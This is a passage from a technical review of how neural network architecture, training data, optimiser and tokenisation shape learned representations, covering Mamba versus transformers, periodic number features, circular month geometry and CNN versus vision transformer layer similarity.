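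Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how it does this. They ran Mamba on a text with a different second token in the pair, inserted selected activations from that run into a run on the original text, and measured how far the score for the correct token fell. Replacing the recurrent state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing the state in any other layer never lowered it by much more than 2.

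Next they looked for the position where the information enters the state. Replacing the input at "Byron" had almost no effect, but replacing it at the token after "Byron" lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. At that token, Mamba's short convolution, which covers four tokens, combines "Ada" and "Byron" and passes both to the state. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off-by-one". Nothing in the architecture requires the delay, and they don't know why it forms.

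In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same shift in a larger model, Mamba-370m. They used sentences that introduce three friends and then describe two of them giving a present, so the model has to name the third. They found that the convolution in layer 39 moved the names one position forward, but they couldn't explain why either.

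Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models of seven designs from scratch on the same synthetic data. Each example was a list of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by one of the keys, and the model had to supply its value. To trace how the models found the value, they corrupted that key in the list, then restored its original representation at one point in the network at a time.

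Restoring the transformer's representation at the value's position just before the second layer recovered the answer completely. The same step hardly helped Mamba, which had usually finished the necessary computation in its first layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to a useful degree, the first layer's convolution had carried the key past its own value to the next key in the list, again one token late.

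When Arora and colleagues then narrowed the convolution to a single token or removed it, Mamba failed to learn the task. In a second task, a key and its value could be several tokens apart, as related words often are in ordinary sentences. Mamba learned this task even without a convolution, and it stored the key at the value, as a transformer does.

The off-by-one pattern therefore depends on one small component of Mamba, its convolution, and the effect of removing the convolution depends on the data. But having a convolution doesn't always produce the pattern. Based, a design that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, stored the key at the value on both tasks.

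These findings are compatible with the high correlations between features, because Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, whereas the delay occurs on the way into the recurrent state. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built SAEs for the state itself, with dictionary entries that are matrices of the same shape as the updates Gated DeltaNet writes to its memory. At 92.4% of the positions tested, replacing an update with the most active dictionary entry changed the model's predictions less than deleting the update did.

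But comparing such entries across architectures would be difficult. When Young retrained the SAE with a different seed, fewer than 1% of the entries recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Because so few entries match even between seeds, a failure to match individual entries between Mamba-2 and RWKV, for example, would be weak evidence that the two learn different features. Transformers also have no fixed-size state to compare.

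Architecture can also affect the vectors a network learns. *Retrievit* (2026) compares transformers, state-space models and hybrids on a synthetic task in which some tokens stand for positions in a sequence. The models with state-space layers learned similar vectors for nearby positions, although the training objective did not require it. The transformers did not, with or without positional encodings, which supply each token's place in the input. This is a single artificial task, but it shows that networks with different architectures can learn different representations from the same data.

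### The overall shape of the activations

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran half a million tokens of educational web text through Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. They found a single dominant direction in Pythia, a transformer, and a more even spread in Mamba.

One of their measures, RankMe, estimates how many directions a model effectively uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the activation matrix, which indicate how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, then

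$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

In 2,048 dimensions, the score ranges from 1, when only one singular value is non-zero, to 2,048, when all are equal. Mamba scored higher than Pythia in all but the final layers. Falcon and FalconMamba, which have seven billion parameters each, showed the same contrast. Two other transformer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2, also had a dominant direction. The measurements changed by at most about 1% when repeated on five samples of text.

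Despite being lopsided, the transformer's activations appear to hold about as much information as Mamba's in most layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed each layer's activation vectors through a narrow bottleneck, rebuilt them and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At each bottleneck width, the change was very similar in the two architectures, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive.

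They also looked at how much space facts take up. Their test sentences covered 41 relations, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and a probe had to identify the answer from the activation vector at the end of its name. They restricted the probe to a small number of dimensions $r$ by writing its weights as a product of two matrices,

$$W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m}$$

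where $d$ is the width of the model and $m$ the number of possible answers. For the same $r$, the probes were about equally accurate on Pythia and Mamba. Removing the directions with the most variance also did similar damage in both. The dominant direction in transformers therefore doesn't seem to hold an unusual amount of factual information, at least not in a form that such a probe can read.

The two models look much more alike when compared by which tokens they represent as similar. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens in context and found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Pythia and Mamba shared many of these neighbours at corresponding depths, and so did the Falcon pair. Unrelated representations would share only about 0.1% of them, so chance cannot explain the overlap.

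The CKA results are less reliable. Before whitening, the average score was 0.52 on general text but 0.78 on sentences about a single relation, and the gap remained after whitening. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take this as evidence that the models organise individual topics similarly despite their different overall shapes. But the dataset has at most 1,000 facts per relation, compared with about 10,000 tokens of general text, and the CKA scores expected by chance rise as samples get smaller.

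If activations spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated models would score about 0.67 with 1,000 examples and 0.17 with 10,000. Real activations spread less evenly, so the chance scores are probably lower. Sample size could still explain part of the gap, and a shuffled baseline for each sample would show how much.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training to see when the similarities appear. After 5,000 steps, or about 4% of training, Pythia's local neighbourhoods resembled those of the finished Mamba about as closely as those of the finished Pythia. The share of variance along the dominant direction didn't settle until about 25% of training. RankMe rose and then fell.

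This timing would make sense if both architectures quickly learn which tokens occur in similar contexts, since either can represent that regularity of the text. However, no copies of Mamba from partway through training were available, so it is unclear whether Mamba reaches this point as early as Pythia.

### Is attention responsible for the dominant direction?

Pythia and Mamba differ in more than attention, so comparing them can't establish what causes the dominant direction. Hybrid models help because they contain both attention and Mamba layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz examined Jamba2, a three-billion-parameter model that places attention layers at intervals among Mamba layers. All its layers share the same training run, data and residual stream.

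After each attention layer in Jamba2, the dominant direction's share of the variance rose and RankMe fell. Both moved steadily back over the following Mamba layers, until the next attention layer reversed them. Differences in data or random starts can't produce such a swing within a single network, and neither can a gradual trend with depth. The paper's text also reports that IsoScore rose after attention layers, though higher values on this third measure mean a more even spread. That may be a slip, since it contradicts the other two measures and the paper's own conclusion.

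*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) offers a possible reason why attention would have this effect. A transformer computes its attention weights from dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. During training, both sets drift along a shared direction, which makes the dot products larger in absolute value and allows attention to concentrate sharply on a few tokens. The paper also found lopsided activations in character-level transformers and in transformers trained on data other than text, so properties of word tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

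A related phenomenon is massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in the activation vectors of a few tokens, often the first token in a text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how they stay in largely the same coordinates whatever the input and coincide with attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the attention. It also mentions a theory that massive activations make one direction dominate.

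Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tested the role of attention by training 24-layer hybrids from scratch. Each had one full attention layer, placed near the beginning, in the middle or near the end, and Gated DeltaNet in all the other layers. A spike of massive activations always formed just before the attention layer. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between Pythia and Mamba, because the hybrids' architecture and training differed only in the position of the attention layer.

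Su and colleagues examined hybrids in which one layer in twelve used full attention and the rest were recurrent, testing five kinds of recurrent layer. In at least 99.4% of cases, the largest activation in a run of recurrent layers came immediately before the next attention layer. Activations dropped less between these spikes in hybrids with more attention layers. In a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, they fell to an average of 18% of the neighbouring spikes when one layer in twelve used attention, but only to 78% when one in three did. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 public hybrids with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters, including some built on Mamba-2.

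The spikes are important to how these models work. When Su and colleagues set just the four largest entries to zero before each attention layer, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, with the largest drops on tasks that required finding information in a long text. These massive activations probably control attention, since the spike forms in the layer before the attention layer, its token then attracts a large share of the attention, and the attention layer cancels most of the spike.

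It isn't obvious how this fits with the Jamba2 result. In Jamba2, the dominant direction grows stronger after an attention layer, whereas the spikes build up before an attention layer and then mostly disappear. The measurements also differ, since Su and colleagues followed the largest entry at one token, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured variance across half a million tokens. Attention may well cause both effects, but they appear to be distinct.

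Attention is also only one of the factors. Su and colleagues found that adding a gate to the output of the attention layers made the spikes much smaller but didn't remove them. The training recipe matters too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who replaced the standard Adam optimiser and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer without the usual outliers. That transformer could still have a dominant direction, because outliers are large values in particular coordinates, while a dominant direction can be spread across many.

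A dominant direction can make SAEs less reproducible, so it may also have lowered the measured overlap between Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues excluded the start-of-text token from SAE training, which probably removed many of the massive activations but not necessarily the dominant direction.

### Why the same text may not be the reason

None of the studies by Nagaraj and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, or Ben-Artzy and Schwartz varied the training data, so they don't show that Pythia and Mamba have similar features because they were trained on the same text. Nagaraj and colleagues still drew that conclusion from a similar pair of models.

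These comparisons vary the architecture but not the dataset, so they can't show which matters more. The drop from 0.76 to 0.74 suggests that replacing a transformer with Mamba makes little difference on one measure. To compare that with the effect of data, we would also need a Pythia model trained on different text, such as medical papers. If its features matched the original's with an average correlation of 0.75, changing the data would have made even less difference than changing the architecture, but if the average were 0.40, it would have made far more.

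Both models also have a residual stream, represent each token as a vector and are trained to predict the next token. Any of these could help produce similar features, and a comparison that keeps them all fixed can't separate their influence from that of the text. A comparison with a model that has no residual stream would be a harder test of the text's influence.

Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which could be why a larger share of its layers hold simple features. Wang and colleagues also had two Pythia models but only one Mamba, so they couldn't measure how much Mamba models differ from one another. The evidence that architecture causes a difference is stronger where researchers changed one component at a time, as Arora and colleagues did with the convolution and Su and colleagues did with the position of the attention layer.

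It is also unclear whether individual features remain as similar in larger models. Wang and colleagues and Nagaraj and colleagues used models with at most about 170 million parameters. The Falcon comparison included models with up to seven billion parameters, but it compared neighbourhoods and overall shape rather than individual features. The hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters provide evidence only about massive activations.

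*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares features in models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one dictionary of features for two models. Despite the title, all the models are transformers, from families such as Llama and Qwen, so the paper doesn't compare attention with recurrence.

Research on predictions suggests where larger models might differ. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares a transformer with a matched hybrid one token at a time. The difference between them depends on whether predicting the next token requires tracking a changing situation, copying something from earlier in the text, or closing something open, such as a bracket. This isn't direct evidence about what the models represent, because two models can make different predictions with much the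 same features. But features that track a changing situation would be a good place to look for differences, and an average over hundreds of thousands of mostly simple features could easily miss them.

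## What happens to one feature when data and architecture are varied in turn?

The comparisons of Pythia and Mamba varied only the architecture. Fu and colleagues varied the text and the architecture one at a time while tracking a single feature, the way language models represent numbers.

### Periodic number features

The study uses the tokenizer of Llama 3, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. A model with this tokenizer therefore has 1,000 number vectors in its embedding table, which stores one vector per token. If one coordinate of these vectors is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, it repeats every 2 numbers as we count upwards. A coordinate that depends only on the last digit repeats every 10.

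A Fourier transform measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each period. If $e(n)$ is the vector for the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, then

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n)$$

is the component with frequency $\nu$, or period $1/\nu$. Its squared length is the power at that frequency, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

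In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-2 XL's number vectors, and similar patterns in those of other models. GPT-2 XL also relies on the short periods when it adds. After extra training on sums, it got 99.7% of test sums right, but only 27% when they filtered the short periods out of the output of every attention and perceptron layer.

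Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers, state-space models and older word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The same spikes appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people like round numbers.

A spike may therefore reflect nothing more than how common each number is. To find out whether the vectors also sort numbers by their remainders, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, from $e(n)$. For $T = 10$ this is the last digit. They tested each probe on numbers it had not seen and reported Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, or 100%:

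$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

For the last digit, a kappa of 85.4% means the probe is right about 87% of the time, and a kappa of 28.8% means about 36%.

They call the shared spikes spectral convergence, and the arrangement of numbers into linearly separable groups geometric convergence.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for separability but not sufficient. Without power at period $T$ or its harmonics, the groups of numbers that share a remainder modulo $T$ all have the same average vector, so a probe that relies on differences between averages cannot separate them. But the groups can still overlap even when the power is high.

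Their proof uses vectors with a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

where $r = n \bmod T$ and $m$ is the number of complete blocks of $T$ below $n$. Take $T = 2$, so that $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and set $A = 5$. Two choices of $B$ give very different arrangements:

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e(n)$ with $B = 1$ | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
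| $e(n)$ with $B = 6$ | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 24 | 29 |

With $B = 1$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 4 and the odd ones between 5 and 9, so a single cut at 4.5 separates them. With $B = 6$, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut classifies more than six of the ten correctly. If 1,000 numbers alternated this way, the best possible accuracy would be 50.1%.

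Yet the power at period 2 is 62.5 in both rows, because in each row the odd numbers are on average 5 higher than the even ones. Even with $B = 6$, this is about 2.5 times the power at the nearest other frequency, so a plot of the spectrum would show a peak.

Real number vectors have many coordinates (1,024 in these experiments), and a probe can use any direction. What matters is whether the groups are far apart in some direction compared with the spread inside each group. Fisher's discriminant measures this as

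$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

where $S_B$ describes the scatter between the group averages and $S_W$ the scatter within the groups. Fourier power fixes only the total size of $S_B$. An LSTM in the study had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. Anyone who looked only at the spectrum would have concluded that the LSTM had learned the feature better, when in fact a probe could not find the last digit at all.

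### Changing the text

To test the effect of data, Fu and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter transformer on educational web text, then repeated the training under various restrictions.

Two of these restrictions changed the text. One replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts. The new numbers still followed one another in a natural order but no longer fitted the words around them. The other drew every number at random according to its overall frequency. The remaining restrictions left the text alone and limited attention to either a stretch containing only a few numbers or a window of fixed length.

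| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers within reach | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers within reach | 53.0% |
| Only 1 number within reach | 45.0% |
| Window of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Window of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Window of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Window of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | chance |

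The spikes survived all of these changes. Random replacement keeps the frequency of each number, which is apparently enough to produce the spikes, but it removes everything the model could learn about a number from the surrounding text, and separability disappears. The surrounding text evidently contains a lot of information, because the probe still finds the last digit almost half the time when a two-token window limits the model to learning from adjacent pairs. For example, a dollar sign may well precede 99 more often than 98.

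The surrounding words and the other numbers in a text each give some separability on their own, but far less than the original text does. When the context contains only one number, the model has to learn from the words around it. When the numbers are replaced with numbers from other texts, the words are misleading, and the model can learn only from the other numbers.

It is harder to say how much data and architecture each contribute. The cuts that isolate a number also remove words around it, so part of the drop from 85.4% to 45.0% could come from missing words rather than missing numbers. Limiting the reach of attention is also arguably a change to the architecture, since it alters how information moves between positions. The two conditions with rewritten numbers are the clearest evidence that data matter.

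The feature may also be useful. Fu and colleagues trained the original model and the random-number model further on sums with six and nine digits, and the original learned them much faster. However, the random-number model had never seen a number in a meaningful context, so it probably lacked other knowledge about numbers too.

### Changing the architecture

Next they kept the text fixed and changed the architecture, using two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. These are the scores for the last digit:

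| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| LSTM | chance | not reported |

The first three architectures had fairly similar results. The LSTM scored near chance for every remainder, and a version with four layers instead of twelve did no better. The LSTM's Fourier spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, which suggests that its number vectors held little information beyond how common each number is.

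All four models have the same kind of embedding table, with 1,024 values per token, so an LSTM could store exactly the same vectors for numbers as the transformer. The LSTM's architecture makes training less likely to arrive at the feature, which is an inductive bias rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

Unlike Pythia and Mamba, the LSTM has no residual connections. When Fu and colleagues added them, its kappa rose from chance to 85% for distinguishing even from odd numbers and to 39% for the last digit.

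That fixes only part of the problem, and the remaining gap has several possible causes. The original LSTM also lacks the normalisation layers that keep activations at a stable scale in the other models. It has 101 million parameters outside the embedding table, compared with 185 to 189 million in the others. Its gated recurrence may therefore have little to do with the failure.

Residual connections aren't necessary for some separability either. Word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors without a deep network, reached 29.3% on the same text, which was better than a twelve-layer LSTM.

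Fu and colleagues also probed eight public models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including two state-space models. Kappa was at least 98% in all of them for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The models also represent these remainders for longer numbers, which they have to assemble from several tokens. In seven models with up to eight billion parameters, a probe on a middle layer identified the last digit of numbers up to 999,999 almost perfectly.

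Kappa varies more across models for other remainders. For division by 7, it was near chance in seven of the eight models but 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. For division by 3, it was 99.4% in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 73.7% in a Llama transformer with 3.2 billion. These models also differ in their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture.

### Changing the optimiser

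The optimiser affected the scores about as much as the choice among the three modern architectures. Switching the transformer from AdamW to Muon raised kappa by 13.3 points, while the three architectures differed by at most 10.4 points when they shared an optimiser. Mamba-2 scored highest with AdamW and the transformer with Muon, so a comparison with only one optimiser would have given a misleading ranking.

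To see why an optimiser could affect features, it helps to compare the updates. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, describe both for a single weight matrix $W$. Each optimiser keeps a running average $M$ of recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the error. AdamW divides each entry of $M$ by that entry's recent typical size. Muon treats $M$ as a whole and writes it as $M = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of a set of independent directions. It then discards the strengths:

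$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradient is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon still moves equally far in both.

Ruan and colleagues compared the optimisers Muon and Adam, keeping architecture and data fixed and tuning each optimiser separately. Muon produced activations that spread over more directions, as measured by effective rank, which is closely related to RankMe. Averaged over layers, effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in a GPT-2 model, and 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam in a vision transformer. In most layers, Muon also produced a wider gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

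*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a disadvantage of the Muon optimizer. Plain gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at the same rate. In a toy task, a simplified version of Muon tended not to learn representations that generalise. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), Muon beat Adam with three architectures on a collection of 3D shapes, roughly matched it on one molecular dataset and did worse on another.

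None of this explains why AdamW worked better than Muon for Mamba-2 in the number experiments. The difference was only 3.4 points, and Fu and colleagues used the same learning rates for all three architectures, so better tuning might remove or reverse it. Their Muon runs also used AdamW for the embedding table, so Muon influenced the number vectors only indirectly, through the rest of the network.

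### Tokenisation and number base

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into chunks of three, the models developed the usual spikes and almost perfect separability for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. When every number and answer fitted into one token, separability stayed near chance and the spectra varied from run to run.

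Suppose the model adds 457,812 and 120,345 and writes the answer, 578,157, in three-digit chunks. To produce the last chunk, it has to add 812 and 345, which gives 1,157, and keep only the remainder after division by 1,000, which is 157. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, that remainder also determines whether the answer is even and what its last digit is. The model uses the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so learning to predict the remainder also shapes the embedding table. If the whole answer is a single token, the model doesn't have to take a remainder and can solve the sums in other ways.

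The earlier results for GPT-2 fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on single-token sums, it developed no such spikes and often missed the answer by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got only 54% of sums right, but it got 100% right when its number vectors were taken from a pretrained model and held fixed. The smaller model could use the feature when it was supplied, but training on the sums alone hadn't produced it.

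Long and short sums also differ in other ways. For example, there are only about 500,000 different sums with single-token numbers. In a closer comparison, Fu and colleagues kept the task at six-digit addition and changed only the tokenizer. The model learned the feature when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This test is still imperfect, because a vocabulary of six-digit numbers has up to a million vectors to train instead of a thousand.

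The number base matters too. On sums written in base 10, the models learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they learned them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they learned none. The proposed reason is that a remainder problem for 10 splits into independent problems for 2 and 5, and one for 15 splits into 3 and 5, but 16 has no such split because it is a power of 2. This fits the three cases, but it is surprising that the base-16 model didn't even separate even numbers from odd ones, since the last digit shows whether a number is even in base 16 as well.

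Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) show in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the effect of tokenisation can come from the output rather than the input. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and chose separately whether the question and the answer used one token per digit or one per number. They wrote the digits in reverse, so the model had to produce the units first.

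They then probed the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. In models that answered digit by digit, the probe could read the units, but its accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. In models that answered with a single token, it could read all three digits by the last layer. The format of the question made little difference. In these experiments, tokenisation acts like part of the objective because it determines how much of the answer the model has to work out at once.

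The single-token models that Baeumel and colleagues studied represented individual digits, whereas those of Fu and colleagues did not. The two results are compatible because Baeumel and colleagues looked at activations during the calculation, not at the embedding table, and a feature can be present in one part of a network and missing from another.

### How text can produce circles

Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle and historical years along an open curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace both shapes to a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear near each other, relative to how common they are, depends mainly on the interval between them. For example, January appears near March about as often as June appears near August.

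They derive the result for word embeddings, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Training approximately breaks down a large table whose entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. Apart from a constant, this is the quantity that Huh and colleagues expect ideal representations to match. The word vectors are built from the table's leading eigenvectors, its strongest independent patterns.

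If the entries for months depend only on the interval, each row of that part of the table is the previous row shifted by one month. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. Let $x$ run from −1 to 1 over the year. Up to a common factor, a month's vector is then

$$\big(a_1 \cos \pi x,\; a_1 \sin \pi x,\; a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\; a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\; \ldots\big), \qquad a_n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

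where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association between months fades with distance. The first two coordinates trace a circle. The $a_n$ shrink as $n$ grows, so faster waves add only ripples. Years don't wrap around, and the corresponding calculation gives an open curve.

These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer. The curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of Wikipedia articles cover. Gemma's tokeniser splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have more similar activations than the theory predicts.

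The circle is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months appear together, and the word embeddings still put the months in a circle in the correct order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August. Ten such words were enough to recover the order of the months. A feature that survives an edit to the training text may therefore still come from the data, through patterns that the edit left intact.

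The training recipe also affects how features are arranged. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. Correlations between words produced clusters and cycles, and these arrangements were more common with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training.

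Word embeddings form a circle of months without attention or recurrence, so the circle requires neither. This strongly supports a data-side explanation, but the proof doesn't cover transformers, and a match with one model doesn't establish what caused that model's circle. An architecture can also fail to learn a pattern that the text contains. The LSTM trained on the same text as the transformer but missed the last digit.

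A model may also have the circle without using it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although rotating along the circle of months would be a natural method.

When researchers copied part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model often answered 14 or 114, and never a month. The model adds using number features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and 28 neurons in one layer perform much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The circle of months is present where the model processes the word "August", but the probes found no circle for the answer where the model combines the two inputs. The symmetry in the text may therefore explain the geometry,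 but not this calculation.

### How far the number results generalise

Changing either the text or the architecture alone removed the separable number feature, so neither is sufficient by itself to produce it, at least in models of this size. This counts against the simplest version of Betker's claim that models trained on the same dataset end up at the same point. But Betker assumes enough weights and training time, which a small LSTM trained on ten billion tokens may not have.

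The results don't show whether data or architecture matters more. Randomizing the numbers and switching to the LSTM were both extreme changes, because no ordinary corpus has randomly chosen numbers and the LSTM was the only one of the four architectures without residual connections. Switching among the three modern architectures moved kappa by at most about ten points. A comparable test of data would measure the same score after a realistic change of corpus, say from educational web pages to news, but the study doesn't include one.

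It also changed the text only for the transformer. If swapping the numbers had lowered Mamba-2's score less than the transformer's, the effect of data would depend on the architecture. The LSTM's result already suggests that it does, because the LSTM scored at chance on the original text and random numbers could hardly have lowered its score.

Numbers are an unusually convenient test because a number's last digit is unambiguous. Researchers don't have to match features between models or judge what the features mean, as they do with SAEs. Models may also converge more readily on numbers than on most other features. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found that different families of language models learn equivalent wave-like number vectors, which are largely interchangeable (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*).

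Unlike most features, those in a number's embedding don't depend on context. The embedding table gives the number the same vector in every sentence, before attention or recurrence moves information between tokens. Architectures have more room to differ in features that do depend on context, such as who is speaking or which bracket is still open, but a probe of the embedding table can't detect those.

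The LSTM's failure may not generalise either. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers on sequences from small artificial processes with hidden states in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. In the simplest case, the process has three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each and updates all three after every token. The possible combinations of these probabilities form an intricate pattern inside a triangle.

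A single linear map with a constant shift recovered this pattern from the activations of both architectures. The fit was much worse for untrained networks, so the pattern came from learning. Riechers and colleagues report that networks learn this geometry whenever they predict the sequences well. If the same holds for ordinary text, the LSTM may have missed the last digit because it hadn't learned to predict numbers well. In that case, longer or better training might have given it the feature without changing the architecture.

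## How do convolutional networks and vision transformers differ after training on the same images?

The language models in the number experiments differed mainly in how they move information between tokens, and image networks differ in a similar way. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring parts of an image at each step, while a vision transformer (ViT) can combine any parts, starting in the first layer. After training on the same images, the two clearly differ in where they hold information and at what scale. The evidence that they represent different concepts is much weaker.

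### What convolution builds in

A convolutional layer computes its output at position $p$ from a small window around $p$. For a window of three by three positions,

$$y_p = \sum_{q} w_q\, x_{p+q}$$

where $q$ runs over the nine steps from the centre of the window to its positions, $x_{p+q}$ is the input vector at that position and $w_q$ is a learned matrix. Pixels outside the window have no influence, and $w_q$ doesn't depend on $p$. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right.

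These restrictions greatly reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. A 224-by-224 black-and-white image has 50,176 pixels. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels would need about 2.5 billion weights, whereas a three-by-three convolution needs nine.

The field of view grows with depth. If layer $l$ has a window $k_l$ positions wide and moves it $s_l$ positions at a time, a unit in layer $L$ can depend on a square of pixels with width

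$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{m<l} s_m$$

In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, no unit in the first ten of the 50 layers can depend on more than about a sixth of the image's width, whatever the training data. The first layer uses a window seven pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in a window three positions wide, also moving two positions at a time. Three blocks follow, each with one convolution three positions wide. After these blocks, each unit's field of view is 1 + 6 + 4 + 24 = 35 pixels wide.

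### What a vision transformer has to learn

A typical ViT cuts the same image into 14 rows of 14 patches. It also shares weights, applying the same matrices to every patch, but it has no window. The vectors that mark each patch's position start out as random numbers, so the network starts with no information that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

A ViT can still process images locally, but it has to learn to do so during training. For example, nine heads can together reproduce a three-by-three convolution over patches if one attends only to the patch on the left, another only to the patch above, and so on.

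This suggests that early layers of a convolutional network should hold only local detail, and that its layers should differ a lot from one another, because each covers a wider area of the image than the one before. Early layers of a ViT could hold both local and image-wide information. If a ViT trains on too few images, it may never learn to treat nearby patches as related. Its vector at one patch also need not describe what the image shows there. A convolutional network's local windows might also favour texture over shape, but testing that needs separate experiments.

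### Comparing the layers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) tested several of these expectations in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They compared ResNets and ViTs of several sizes, most of them trained to classify JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. They computed CKA for every pair of layers, within and between networks.

The layers of a ResNet fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late ones, while even distant layers of a ViT were similar. The ResNet also took more layers to reach similar representations. If intermediate steps are counted as layers, the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 were similar to about the lowest 25 of ViT-B/32, a medium-sized ViT with 32-pixel patches. The last third of a ViT's layers was less similar to all parts of the ResNet.

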